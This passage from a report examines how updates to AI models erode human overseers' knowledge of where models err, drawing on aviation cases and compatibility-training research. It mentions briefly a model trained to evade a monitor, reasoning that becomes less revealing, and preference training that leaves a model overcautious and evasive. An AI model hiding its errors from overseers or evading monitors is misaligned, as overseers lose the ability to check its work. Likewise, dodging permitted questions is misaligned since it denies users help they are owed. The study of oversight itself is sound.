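Developers might instead restore the old kind of cue. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model's reasoning for being informative about its output. This improved monitoring for all three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one trained to evade a monitor. The method needs neither labelled examples nor a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach a model to evade one. However, researchers had deliberately degraded these models, and an overseer who had learned to ignore a model's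 reasoning would still have to find out that it had become useful again.

A new cue may not last long if the developer uses overseers' verdicts to train the next model. When an overseer rejects an output because of a tangled function or an invented quotation, training on her verdict rewards outputs without that feature, whether or not they are correct. The risk is smaller if the developer trains on verdicts confirmed by a stronger check, because training then rewards avoiding errors more than hiding them.

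## What happened when pilots and drivers moved to a new version

Most of the people in the experiments on trust had used a machine for only minutes or weeks. Pilots may have thousands of hours of experience before an airline moves them to a new version of an aircraft, and after a crash, investigators reconstruct what the pilots saw, believed and did. An accident report can show how old knowledge did harm on one flight, but not how often that happens, because nobody investigates the flights on which the same knowledge helped.

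### The Kegworth crash

On the evening of 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 took off from London Heathrow for Belfast with 126 people on board. The 737-400 was a new variant of a familiar aircraft, and this one had flown for only 521 hours. Trimble (1990), the investigator in charge, gives the official account in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*.

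At 20:05, as the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The pilots heard a noise, felt heavy vibration and smelled burning, but no alarm sounded. The captain took over the controls and asked the first officer which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer began to say "left", then said it was the right one. Nineteen seconds after the vibration began, the captain told him to throttle it back, and he throttled back the right engine, which was working normally.

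The shuddering stopped within a second or two. The pilots had just disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and this probably allowed the left engine to recover. They naturally concluded that the right engine was the faulty one, and shut it down about two minutes after the vibration began. Meanwhile, the left engine's vibration gauge had gone to the top of its scale and stayed there for about three minutes, but neither pilot remembered seeing it.

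Many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen flames or sparks from the left engine. When the captain announced that he had shut down the right one, some passengers were puzzled, but nobody told the pilots. The attendants later said they hadn't heard him say which engine it was. About seven minutes after the vibration began, the captain started to review what had happened, but a radio message interrupted him and he didn't return to it.

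The damaged engine ran at low power through most of the descent. It failed 2.4 nautical miles from the runway at East Midlands Airport, after the captain had called for more power, and the pilots couldn't restart the other engine in time. The aircraft hit an embankment of the M1 motorway near the village of Kegworth, and 47 people died.

### How much the pilots' old knowledge contributed

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the pilots in the crash were misled by what they knew of earlier 737s, but both are weaker than they first appear.

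The captain said afterwards that he had suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from that engine. Trimble accepts that this might have been fair reasoning on other aircraft the captain had flown. But on the 737-400 both engines supplied the cabin, and the flight deck's air came mostly from the left engine, so fumes on the flight deck suggested, if anything, a problem with the left engine.

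Even so, Trimble doubts that the captain's beliefs about the air supply had much influence. The captain had only seconds to reason about it, and he only later confirmed that there had been smoke in the cabin. Trimble thinks it more likely that the captain simply accepted the first officer's answer.

The captain's distrust of vibration gauges is better evidence. He rarely looked at them because he believed they gave false readings, and on older jets he would have been right. Early gauges also picked up vibration from other sources, such as uneven runways, and airlines removed them from several types of aircraft. The system on the 737-400 used the engine's rotation speeds to filter out most of this other vibration, so its readings were much more reliable. His training on the 737 had not drawn his attention to the improvement.

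But he probably learned this distrust on the McDonnell Douglas DC-9, not on an earlier 737. The 737-300 already had the improved gauges, and he had flown 765 hours on the 300 and 400 variants, according to a bulletin from the AAIB, the UK's accident investigation branch. He had spent hundreds of hours with reliable gauges without coming to trust them, presumably because he seldom looked at them. The doctor who works out younger patients' cases without comparing her answers with the software's has the same problem. Other British Midland pilots did read the gauges. In December 1988, crews of this aircraft had logged brief rises in the right engine's vibration.

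The first officer is a rough comparison, because he had flown jets for only six months and had no experience of the old gauges on them. He missed the reading too, so distrust learned on older aircraft can't be the whole explanation. The gauge was also easy to miss, because its pointer was a small light close to a more prominent number of the same colour, and nothing flashed or sounded when the pointer reached the maximum.

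Both pilots had taken the full course for the 737-300, which included 12 days of instruction followed by practice in a full flight simulator. For the 737-400 they had one more day of training, which covered the differences between the variants and introduced a new electronic engine display. The airline had no simulator with this display, so its pilots were likely to first see abnormal readings on it during a real engine failure in flight. The captain had flown the 737-400 for 23 hours and the first officer for 53.

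In March 1988, after the captain's main training course, Boeing also issued a procedure for high engine vibration. Pilots were to reduce thrust until the gauge reading fell below a set level, but they did not need to shut the engine down. British Midland gave its 737 pilots a copy. Reading a procedure is a poor substitute for practising it, though, and in the simulator these pilots had dealt with virtually every engine problem by shutting the engine down.

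Trimble's main explanation is that the pilots acted hastily, before they had good evidence of which engine was failing and contrary to their training. His summary lists five contributing factors, and knowledge of an older aircraft is not among them. The apparent success of the pilots' first action may have mattered more than the initial mistake. Trimble thinks the accident would probably not have happened if the left engine had kept shuddering after they throttled back the right one.

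### Pilots who alternate between versions

After the Kegworth air crash, investigators surveyed 120 UK pilots who had used the new engine display, over 90% of all such pilots. Fewer than 10% reported any difficulty converting to it. Airlines often assign the same pilots to several variants of an aircraft. Only a few of those surveyed reported even minor difficulty alternating between aircraft with the old and new displays, though alternating might be expected to cause more confusion than a single move from old to new.

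This is evidence against the idea that two versions in one fleet must interfere with each other, but it comes from pilots' opinions, not from tests of their performance. They had probably formed those opinions mostly while the engines were running normally. Trimble suggests that old and new instruments may seem more different when the readings are abnormal. If so, a pilot could alternate between them comfortably for years and still struggle in an emergency. There was a hint of this in the survey. Asked whether the new display was effective in drawing attention to rapid changes, 39% of pilots at other airlines and 64% of those at British Midland said it was not. (The British Midland pilots may have been more critical because of the crash.)

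An overseer could be misled in the same way, because a successor may seem just like the old model when it is right and differ only in the errors it makes.

Airbus pilots have an easier time switching between types, at least in handling. The US Federal Aviation Administration found that the A320, A330 and A340 handle similarly enough to let pilots count recent flying in one towards the recent experience it requires in another. This is good evidence that skill in flying an aircraft can carry over between types. It is weaker evidence about diagnosing faults, which is closer to what an overseer does.

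### How the US regulator decides what carries over

The FAA has a formal procedure for deciding how much training pilots need when they move between variants of an aircraft. The current edition, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), replaced one from 2013. A board of FAA staff compares a base aircraft, which pilots already fly, with a candidate aircraft and grades the differences from A to E, with separate grades for the training and for the check that follows it.

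| Level | Minimum training | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised page of the manual | None at the time |
| B | A lecture, video or computer course | Oral or written exam, or a computer self-test |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces particular systems | Tasks on such a device |
| D | Practice on a device that can fly manoeuvres in real time | Selected manoeuvres on such a device |
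| E | An advanced full flight simulator, or the aircraft itself | Normally a full proficiency check |

Level A covers small differences, such as a radio panel in a new place, that pilots will notice and easily get used to, or that do no harm if pilots forget them. Variants under the same design approval share a type rating, the licence entry that allows a pilot to fly them, as long as the training differences don't exceed Level D. Level E usually means a separate rating. The requirements can also depend on which variant a pilot is moving from. In the FAA's sample table, pilots moving from one variant to another need Level A training, while those moving the other way need Level B.

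The board sets the level through a series of tests. The pilots who take them have experience with the base aircraft, if there is one, but no training on the candidate aircraft.

- T1 checks whether Level A or B is enough. Pilots take a flight check in the base aircraft to establish how well they fly, then another in the candidate.
- T2 compares handling. Pilots fly the same manoeuvres in both aircraft, still without training on the candidate. A failure leads to Level E.
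- T3 tests the training that the manufacturer proposes. After the training, pilots take a check and then fly realistic routes, with typical weather and air traffic control. If the training is at fault, the manufacturer can revise it and try again with different pilots.
- T5 is for a new type, or for one that has failed T2 or T3.

(The remaining tests, T4 and T6, concern how often pilots must practise and whether takeoffs and landings in one aircraft count towards another.)

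T1 and T2 test transfer unusually directly, because experienced pilots take on the new version without preparation and the FAA already has a measure of how they perform on the old one. But the tests include no newcomers for comparison, so they can't show how much experience helped. They show only whether experienced pilots are good enough on the new aircraft, which is reasonable for a regulator's purposes.

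The FAA and the manufacturer agree on how many pilots to test, and a pass is stronger evidence when that number is larger. If one experienced pilot in ten would fail to cope with a new variant, a group of ten test pilots would still all pass 35% of the time. It would take 29 passes with no failures to be 95% confident that fewer than one pilot in ten would fail.

The board can assign Level A or B by analysis alone, without a test flight, if the changes don't affect handling or significantly alter the aircraft's systems or the pilots' procedures. The manufacturer also draws up the initial list of differences and proposes the tests, so the whole procedure depends on the quality of that list.

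### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX 8 is a derivative of the 737-800 with larger engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the oncoming air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If a sensor showed too steep an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS acted again if the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds later.

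The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* lists Level B training as a design objective for the MAX. That level would let pilots of the older 737 switch to the MAX without simulator time, which made it attractive to airlines. Under the FAA's procedure, the differences between two aircraft determine what training pilots need, so a company that has chosen the training in advance has a reason to keep the differences small, or to treat them as small.

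Indonesian investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. Boeing's safety assessment relied instead on pilots' existing skills. Boeing assumed that if MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it immediately. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow the existing procedure for a "runaway" stabilizer, which includes cutting off its electric motor. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because of them.

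Boeing had pilots respond to the stabilizer's movement in a simulator, but didn't simulate the faults that might cause it. A faulty sensor would also set off several warnings, which these pilots didn't get. In Arkansas Online's *NTSB raises pilot overload issue* (2019), Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, says nobody evaluated the actual scenario in the simulator.

Three crews then met it in the air. Two of them were flying the same Lion Air aircraft, one after the other.

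| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor's reading above the right's | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| What the crew did | Reversed several movements, then cut off the motor, restored it and cut it off again | Reversed more than 20 movements, but not the last few in full | Reversed two movements at least partly, then apparently cut off the motor and later restored it |
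| Outcome | Landed | All 189 people died | All 157 people died |

On each flight a stall warning also shook the captain's control column, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings did not match the first officer's. The NTSB found that the crews responded differently from one another and not as Boeing had assumed they would.

One reason may be that the fault looked different from the one in the old procedure, which still applied to the MAX. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. MCAS moved the stabilizer for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had trimmed it back, while they were also dealing with other warnings. The crew that landed worked through three checklists.

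Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow the longstanding procedure. The experience of the crew that landed partly supports this, since they succeeded without any training on MCAS. But their captain left the motor off only after he saw the problem return. The Ethiopian crew also seem to have used the right switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the control column. Shortly before the crash, they apparently switched the motor back on.

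### Transfer and design in the MAX crashes

Much of what went wrong with the MAX had little to do with whether pilots' expertise carried over. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that the Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors, including the decision to let MCAS depend on a single sensor. This design fault would have been dangerous whatever the pilots had flown before. The safety assessment was also flawed because it left out the other warnings.

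Maintenance and crew errors also contributed to the crash. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, the sensor was miscalibrated by 21 degrees, and the crew of the previous flight did not report the stabilizer problem after landing. The investigators also criticised how the pilots of flight 610 worked together, a weakness already seen in training.

The part that does concern transfer is Boeing's estimate of how much old skill would carry over. The crashes are not evidence of negative transfer, because a pilot who had never flown a 737 would have known no more about MCAS and probably less about the trim switches. Experience most likely helped, but not as much or as quickly as Boeing had assumed. (The NTSB stressed that it was examining those assumptions and not judging the pilots' actions.)

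MCAS also shows a danger in making a new version feel like the old one. It was meant to improve the aircraft's handling, so pilots had little reason to notice it when it worked and were likely to discover it only when it failed. A test that compares how two aircraft handle when everything works could miss such a system.

The FAA has since tightened its procedure. Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that before regulators grounded the MAX, the airline pilots in these evaluations typically came from US carriers and did not necessarily represent a range of skill. For larger passenger aircraft, the procedure now calls for pilots with varying experience, including some from foreign airlines.

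Manufacturers of large aircraft should now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and explain how it can fail. For larger passenger aircraft, they should also justify their assumptions about how pilots will respond to a malfunction and how long pilots have before its effects get worse. The FAA also wants the choice of base aircraft to reflect all the changes made over a design's life, because many small changes could add up to a large difference that no single comparison reveals.

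### Drivers and software updates

Drivers get much less preparation than pilots. A software update can change how a partly automated car steers or brakes, and the driver may learn of the change only from a note on the screen. On the FAA's scale, that note would count as Level A training, which is meant for minor differences. Usually nobody checks whether the driver has read it.

Suppose a driver has learned that her car holds its lane well but brakes late for stationary vehicles. An update improves the braking but makes the car less reliable at keeping its lane where the road markings are worn. She will keep watching for stopped traffic and relax on roads with worn markings, even though those roads now require more of her attention. The doctor had the same problem with elderly patients, but the driver may have only a second or two to react.

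The drivers in the simulator study described earlier started watching the road more as soon as their car swerved. She would probably do the same after her first fright. But unlike them, she could be hurt, and the first error she notices may be a crash. She would also have to work out how far to generalise, which the simulator didn't test. After one bad moment on a worn road, she might learn to watch the markings, or she might just trust the car less everywhere.

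### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The FAA's procedure depends on being able to list what has changed. A table shows each difference, whether it affects the aircraft's handling or the pilots' procedures, and the training it requires. Engineers can draw up the table because they make most of the changes deliberately and one part at a time. But retraining an AI model adjusts many of its internal values at once, and nobody decides case by case which answers will change.

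Developers can find some of the changes by testing, as Xu and Wu did when they ran successive GPT models 50 times on each question. This testing produces a list of test questions, whereas a pilot's table describes features of the aircraft that stay the same on every flight. An overseer would still have to work out what the questions have in common.

The contrast is not absolute. Boeing discovered through testing and analysis that the MAX's larger engines had a side effect on handling, much as a developer might discover a new weakness in a model. And a complete list doesn't help if it stays with the manufacturer. Boeing knew about MCAS, but it wasn't in the pilots' manual.

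An aircraft's handling is also easier to sample than a language model's errors. Two aircraft of the same variant respond to the controls in nearly the same way, so a few dozen manoeuvres can reveal a good deal about how that variant handles. A language model's errors may be scattered over many kinds of work and vary from one try to the next, so a test of overseers based on T1 would need far more cases to be equally informative.

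In other respects, overseers are better off than pilots. The Kegworth crew chose the wrong engine within 19 seconds, while someone reviewing a document or a program can usually take several minutes and can ask a colleague. Pilots may fly for years without an engine failure, whereas most AI models make errors often enough for an overseer to learn from them, if she finds out about them.

But models change much faster than aircraft. A pilot may fly the same variant for years, whereas the name deepseek-chat covered ten releases in nineteen months. If each release had made only 5% of an overseer's remaining knowledge obsolete, and none had restored any, about 40% of what she knew at the start would have been out of date by the end. She could have missed this if she compared each release only with the one before it, because each change would have been small.

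## Keeping or restoring overseers' accuracy after an update

A developer can limit how much an update changes a model, but a successor that keeps the old model's correct answers may be less accurate than it could have been. An employer can also help overseers relearn the model before they return to work, though they are not reviewing its work in the meantime.

### Training a successor to keep old successes

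A developer trains a model to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* adds a penalty for new errors to the ordinary loss L:

new loss = L + λ·D.

The new model is trained to minimize L + λD, where L is the ordinary loss and D is an added penalty. D equals L on cases the old model got right and zero on all others, and the developer chooses the weight λ. If λ is 2, an error on a patient whom the old model judged correctly is penalized three times as heavily as the same error on a patient whom it misjudged.

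Suppose, for example, that ten patients have identical records and that six of them will be readmitted to hospital. The old version predicted no readmission for all ten, so it was right about four. After ordinary retraining, the successor gives each patient a 60% chance of readmission and predicts it for all ten. It is right about six patients but makes four new errors. With the penalty, those four patients count 1 + λ times each in training, and the successor's estimate becomes

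6 / (6 + 4(1 + λ)).

At λ = 1, the estimate is 43%, so the successor predicts no readmission, as the old version did. It makes no new errors, but it is now wrong about six patients instead of four.

In this example the prediction changes back once λ is above 0.5. If nine of the ten patients were going to be readmitted, λ would have to be above 8. A small penalty therefore brings back old answers mainly where the successor had improved only slightly. This may help explain the results on real records of reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital, where compatibility at first rose with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy much more. The researchers trained the old models on 200 records and the successors on 5,000, a much larger jump than a routine update would involve. They also didn't test whether people worked better with successors trained with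 the penalty.

"Updates in Human-AI Teams" compared a penalty for new errors with two kinds of imitation. In one, the successor learned to match the old model's probabilities on every case, including those the old model got wrong. In the other, it matched them only where the old model was right. Even then, if the old model gave a correct answer a probability of only 55%, imitation pulls the successor towards 55%, while the penalty pulls it towards 100%. The penalty gave the best trade-off between accuracy and compatibility with the old model on all three sets of records, probably because the old models were less accurate and their confidence wasn't worth copying.

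### Fitting an update to one overseer

A general penalty discourages new errors on every case the old model got right, but any one overseer sees only some of those cases. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who specialises in moles on the face. An update raises her software's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on faces to 60%. She would be better off with an update that avoided new errors on faces, even if it made more of them elsewhere.

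Martinez and colleagues' method gives extra weight in training to a user's past cases, to those of them that the old model got right, or to both. It tries eight combinations of weights for each user and keeps the one that does best on held-out cases. They report an average improvement of around 20% over the general penalty, and of about 300% for one user. These percentages are gains in the area under a curve of accuracy against compatibility, so a 20% improvement doesn't mean 20% fewer errors.

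Gains also varied widely around the average among the ten users in that experiment. One user gained 300%, the middle of the group gained about 10%, and three did slightly worse than with the general penalty. Gains tended to be larger for users whose cases were unlike everyone else's. The "users" were students, and the model predicted their answers to exercises, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone relying on the predictions made better decisions.

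If each doctor in a hospital had a personal version of the model, two doctors could get different predictions for the same patient, and a doctor covering for a colleague would be working with a model she didn't know.

### Compatibility in language models

Companies often adapt a general language model to one task by training a small add-on called an adapter, and they have to train a new adapter when the underlying model changes. MUSCLE, a method Echterhoff and colleagues propose, trains the new adapter further, using the old and new versions of the adapted model as teachers. The adapter learns to match the new version on tokens of the training text that it predicts correctly, and the old version on tokens that it predicts wrongly.

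The table shows how this changed the share of all answers that flipped from right to wrong, and the successor's accuracy.

| Update and test | Negative flips, without → with MUSCLE | Accuracy, without → with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 → 2, language understanding | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2, language understanding | 3.1% → 3.3% | 78.0% → 77.9% |
| Phi 1.5 → 2, school maths | 5.9% → 4.2% | 48.2% → 50.7% |
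| Phi 1 → 1.5, school maths | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

For Llama there was no trade-off, since flips fell by 40% and accuracy rose. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combined knowledge from the two versions. Better accuracy alone would have removed some flips, but it doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, because the errors that Llama 2 shared with Llama 1 fell by only about 15%, and the share of its errors that were new fell from 38% to 30%.

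MUSCLE worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate and did little when the successor was much better. This is useful because overseers are least likely to suspect new errors when accuracy has barely changed. Even in the best case, however, six in ten flips remained.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that when a successor can't get a case right, it should at least repeat the old version's mistake, because users may have developed ways of coping with it. In one comparison, learning from the old version wherever the adapter was wrong cut flips by 34%, compared with 20% when learning only where the old version was right. This differs from the earlier result on imitation, perhaps because MUSCLE copies the old version only where the successor is failing anyway.

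Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FlipGuard*, apply a similar idea to training on human preferences. This training can make a model too cautious. Asked for the toughest questions in the world, their model listed some before the training and avoided a direct answer after it. FlipGuard compares the model with its earlier self during training and adds a penalty only where it has got worse:

loss = preference loss + γ · (distance from the earlier model, if the new response is worse).

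In one version of the method, "worse" means a reward model gives the new response a lower score. In the other, it means the model has become less likely to produce the response that people preferred.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on each of four sets of preferences and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its responses before and after training. In all eight cases, FlipGuard reduced the share of responses that got worse, by between 2 and 26 percentage points. Plain imitation of the earlier model increased that share in three cases. FlipGuard usually also raised the share of responses that beat the earlier model's, but in one case that share fell from 50.0% to 44.1%.

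The reward model's scores determine which answers FlipGuard protects. If the reward model scores a convincing wrong answer above a plain correct one, as the reward models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could, training replaces the correct answer and FlipGuard doesn't prevent this.

A more recent method is for updates that add categories, as when the chest X-ray tool went from three types of lesion to nine. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) point out that each added category leaves less room between the existing ones, so a small shift can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They add a constant to the new categories' scores during training, which makes the model learn to recognise the old categories by a wider margin, and remove it afterwards. The new model also learns from both the old model and an ordinary successor,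 so that it doesn't neglect the new categories.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the negative flip rate fell from 9.15% to about 6%. The ordinary successor was worse than the old model on the old categories, with an error rate of 28.4% against 25.6%. One version of the new method brought this down to 24.7% without raising the error rate over all categories. An overseer's knowledge of the first three lesion types would probably last longer under such an update, though it would tell her nothing about the other six. (Ricci and colleagues tested everyday images, not X-rays.)

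### When old behaviour is not worth keeping

Preserving the behavior users expect from a model isn't always safe. Before preference training, the model in the main FlipGuard example answers dangerous questions as readily as harmless ones. A user accustomed to this would find a safer successor less compatible with their expectations. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that a successor trained on the old model's outputs may inherit its biases, though they did not investigate this.

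The compatibility score avoids part of this problem because it counts only cases the old model got right. But someone has to decide what "right" means, and preserving the old model's correct predictions can still do harm. In the ten-patient example, the penalty protected four patients by giving up correct predictions for the other six.

Whether a more compatible successor helps also depends on who is checking. In an earlier example, an old model erred on 200 of 1,000 cases and its successor erred on 150, including 60 that the old model got right. Suppose the developer could instead release a more compatible successor that errs on 170 cases, including only 20 that the old model got right. The experienced overseer checks exactly the 200 cases the old model got wrong, and a newcomer checks 200 at random.

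| | More accurate successor | More compatible successor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 150 | 170 |
| Errors the experienced overseer misses | 60 | 20 |
| Errors the newcomer misses | 120 | 136 |

The less accurate model is much safer with the experienced overseer but somewhat more dangerous with the newcomer. As people who knew the old model leave or relearn, the case for compatibility weakens, but the model remains less accurate. A developer whose customers include many newcomers, or many people who don't check the model's output at all, would do better to release the more accurate version and explain what has changed.

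### Showing people the right example of a change

The best direct evidence on explaining an update comes from an experiment with a simple computer game. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat had people watch an agent move around a grid, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost points for red balls, lava and each step. They recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280, excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check.

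Participants first learned the rules and played three practice games themselves. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program replaced the agent rather than retraining it. It chose from a set of agents that the researchers had trained in advance with different preferences, picking the one that agreed best with the corrections so far. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. Each group then saw something different.

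| Group | What they saw after each update | People |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | A message that the agent had changed | 69 |
| Familiar case | Both versions on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random case | Both versions on a board picked at random | 76 |
| Greatest contrast | Both versions on a board where their scores differed most | 73 |

People in the last three groups chose whether to accept the update. A choice was correct if the chosen version scored better on average across 18 boards. When the update was harmful, people who saw the greatest contrast chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar case. Random guessing would have given 50%, so the familiar case seems to have left people too ready to accept harmful updates.

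When an update helped on the board they had just corrected, 89.8% of the familiar-case group recognised this, compared with 77.7% of the greatest-contrast group. But the familiar-case group wrongly assumed that an improvement on that board meant an improvement elsewhere. An overseer who tests a successor model with her favourite questions could easily make the same mistake.

In the notice-only group, where the program adopted every update, about 65% of updates improved the average score. If 35 of every 100 updates were harmful, people shown the familiar case would accept about 20 of the harmful ones, and people shown the greatest contrast would accept about 10. The greatest-contrast group ended up with better agents than the notice-only group (an average score of 9.77 against 8.11). At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play a round for a bonus. People in the greatest-contrast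 group chose the agent most often, though the difference from the familiar-case group could be due to chance.

The participants did not seem to know which demonstration helped most. The groups were about equally satisfied, and those who saw the familiar case were the most likely to say that the demonstration showed how their feedback had changed the agent. Asking overseers which training method they liked would therefore not help an employer choose the better one.

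A real overseer has a harder task than the players did. The players knew the scoring rules and could watch every move, so they could recognise a worse agent fairly easily once they saw it on a revealing board. They weren't professionals, and none had long experience with the old agent. They also only had to decide which version was better overall. An overseer usually has no say in which version is used and needs to know where the successor makes mistakes, which would take a contrasting example for each important kind of case.

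In the game, the program could pick the most revealing board because it could calculate both agents' scores on it. To find such examples for a medical or legal model, the developer would need cases with known answers. A single dramatic failure could also turn people against a good update, although there was no sign of this in the game, where the greatest-contrast group judged helpful updates at least as well as the familiar-case group.

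### Release notes

The easiest remedy is a written notice that overseers' old knowledge may be out of date. Without one, they might need to see hundreds of outputs to find out. In the chat logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, people who had chosen a new model seem to have started experimenting again. *Assessing Policy Updates* also cites research in which merely telling users about an update helped to repair their trust after the AI had failed. But the notice repairs trust whether or not the update fixed the fault.

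The notice-only group in the game had no decision to make, so their results can't show how well people judge an update from a message. Their message also didn't describe what had changed. A better one would name the kinds of case on which the AI had become less reliable. The doctor needs to be told "more errors on patients over 75", and a higher overall accuracy figure could do harm by encouraging her to check less. In Cleveland, the vendor advertised better performance, but the radiologists needed to know that the average calcium score for patients without stents would fall by about a third.

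*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* casts doubt on whether developers can often write such notes. An update may change a model's behaviour in ways nobody can summarise in terms people understand, and experts may not have time to study frequent changes. This is a good reason not to rely on notes alone, but a weak one for leaving out the changes the developer does know about. The paper treats training for compatibility and retraining people as complementary.

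### Running both versions side by side

An organisation that can still use the old model can give both versions the same work for a while and compare the results. Businesses have long done this when replacing other kinds of software. Running both takes more computing and staff time, but the old system remains available if the new one fails.

Comparing the two versions' answers helps an overseer because what she knows about the old version still applies to its successor wherever they give the same answer, and only the disagreements are new to her.

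If each of the same 1,000 cases has a yes-or-no answer, the old model and its more accurate successor disagree on 170 of them, which are the 60 new errors and the 110 old errors that the successor corrected. If the overseer checks all 170, she catches every new error. Both models make the other 90 errors, so she can look for them where the old model failed. If she knows exactly where it failed, she catches all 150 errors with 260 checks. A newcomer who checked the 170 disagreements and 90 other cases at random would catch about 70 errors.

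Overseers still need experience when they run two versions side by side, because both versions may give the same wrong answer. A newcomer who treats agreement as proof will miss those errors.

The method is harder to use when answers are long, because two summaries of the same conversation will nearly always differ in wording and someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Software can help to rank the differences. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, Sheng and Lu measured how far the probabilities for the options had moved between the two versions. Depending on the update, the probabilities had moved further for a randomly chosen negative flip than for a randomly chosen other case 67% to 77% of the time. This measure identified negative flips better than the successor's low confidence did. For code and maths, no single measure worked reliably. All of these measures also need access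 to probabilities that users of commercial models may not have.

The run also has to be long enough to catch rare errors, which a week's trial could miss altogether. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a new kind of error, an overseer needs about 50 cases if the error affects 6% of them, but about 600 if it affects 0.5%. The provider also has to keep the old version running, but overseers can't count on this, and the Cleveland radiologists could not even switch back to the old version.

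### Sending risky cases to the old model

An organisation might also keep both versions permanently and use the old one for cases where the successor is likely to have got worse. In the example of the doctor, using the old version for elderly patients and the new one for everyone else would remove every error. The doctor could also keep trusting the software's predictions for elderly patients.

Real errors rarely divide so clearly. In three tests, Sheng and Lu measured how differently the two versions behaved to pick the riskiest 10% of cases, and sent those to the old model.

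| Update and task | New errors repaired | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5, school maths | 12 of 45 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, short programs (MBPP) | 8 of 26 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, short programs (HumanEval) | 5 of 17 | +1.8 points |

In each test the old model repaired more than a quarter of the new errors, whereas random selection would have repaired about a tenth. But it also got some cases wrong that the successor would have got right, and on the maths problems these losses were larger than the gains. Even the one clear improvement was only about three programs out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the measure for each test in hindsight, so an organisation using this method on a new update might do worse.

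Sending cases back to the old model can add errors overall, because a better successor has usually corrected more errors than it has introduced. In the example of 1,000 cases, sending a random 100 to the old model would repair six new errors on average and bring back 11 old ones. To reduce errors overall, an organisation has to pick cases in which new errors outnumber corrections, and a measure of disagreement alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

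If an overseer who can check the answers thoroughly reviewed the same 10% of cases, she would correct the new errors without bringing back the old ones, and she could also catch errors that both versions make. Sheng and Lu suggest human review as another use for their signals. Falling back to the old model makes most sense where nobody has time for this review, or where a simple rule, such as one based on the patient's age, separates the cases each version handles better.

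With fallback, the overseer also has to remember two error boundaries. Unless each output shows which version produced it, she may judge it by what she knows about the other version.

### Retesting overseers on known errors

Airlines don't assume that a pilot can fly a new aircraft variant just from reading about it, and the US regulator requires a practical check for larger differences. An employer could similarly test overseers, before they resume work, on a set of the successor's outputs in which specialists have already found the errors. Running the old and new models side by side would supply good material for the test, because checking where their outputs disagree shows which errors are new and which old ones have gone.

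The test should include both, along with errors the two versions share and ordinary correct outputs. The correct outputs show whether an overseer has simply become suspicious of everything.

At 27 minutes a check, a test that asked an overseer to check 50 wrong and 50 correct outputs in full would take 45 hours. But an update mostly damages an overseer's sense of what to check, and an employer can test that separately by asking only which outputs she would accept and which she would examine. Players of the Marvin game made essentially this decision in every round. At a minute each, the same 100 outputs would take less than two hours.

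Much smaller tests would measure one person's accuracy only roughly. If an overseer flags 14 of 20 errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If she flags 35 of 50, the range is 55% to 82%. An employer who wants to know whether the update has hurt the team as a whole can pool everyone's results and get a more precise estimate from the same effort.

The test can double as training if overseers see the right answer after each decision. In the Marvin game, people given this feedback recovered after an update, although the boundaries they had to learn were unusually simple. The final test then needs different cases from the practice ones, so that an overseer can't pass by remembering them. Even so, the test will probably overstate somewhat how well she catches errors at work, because half the outputs in it are wrong and people miss more errors when errors are rare. For a more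 realistic measure, an employer could mix a few known errors into her ordinary work and remove any that she misses before they reach a patient or customer.

### What the law requires after an update

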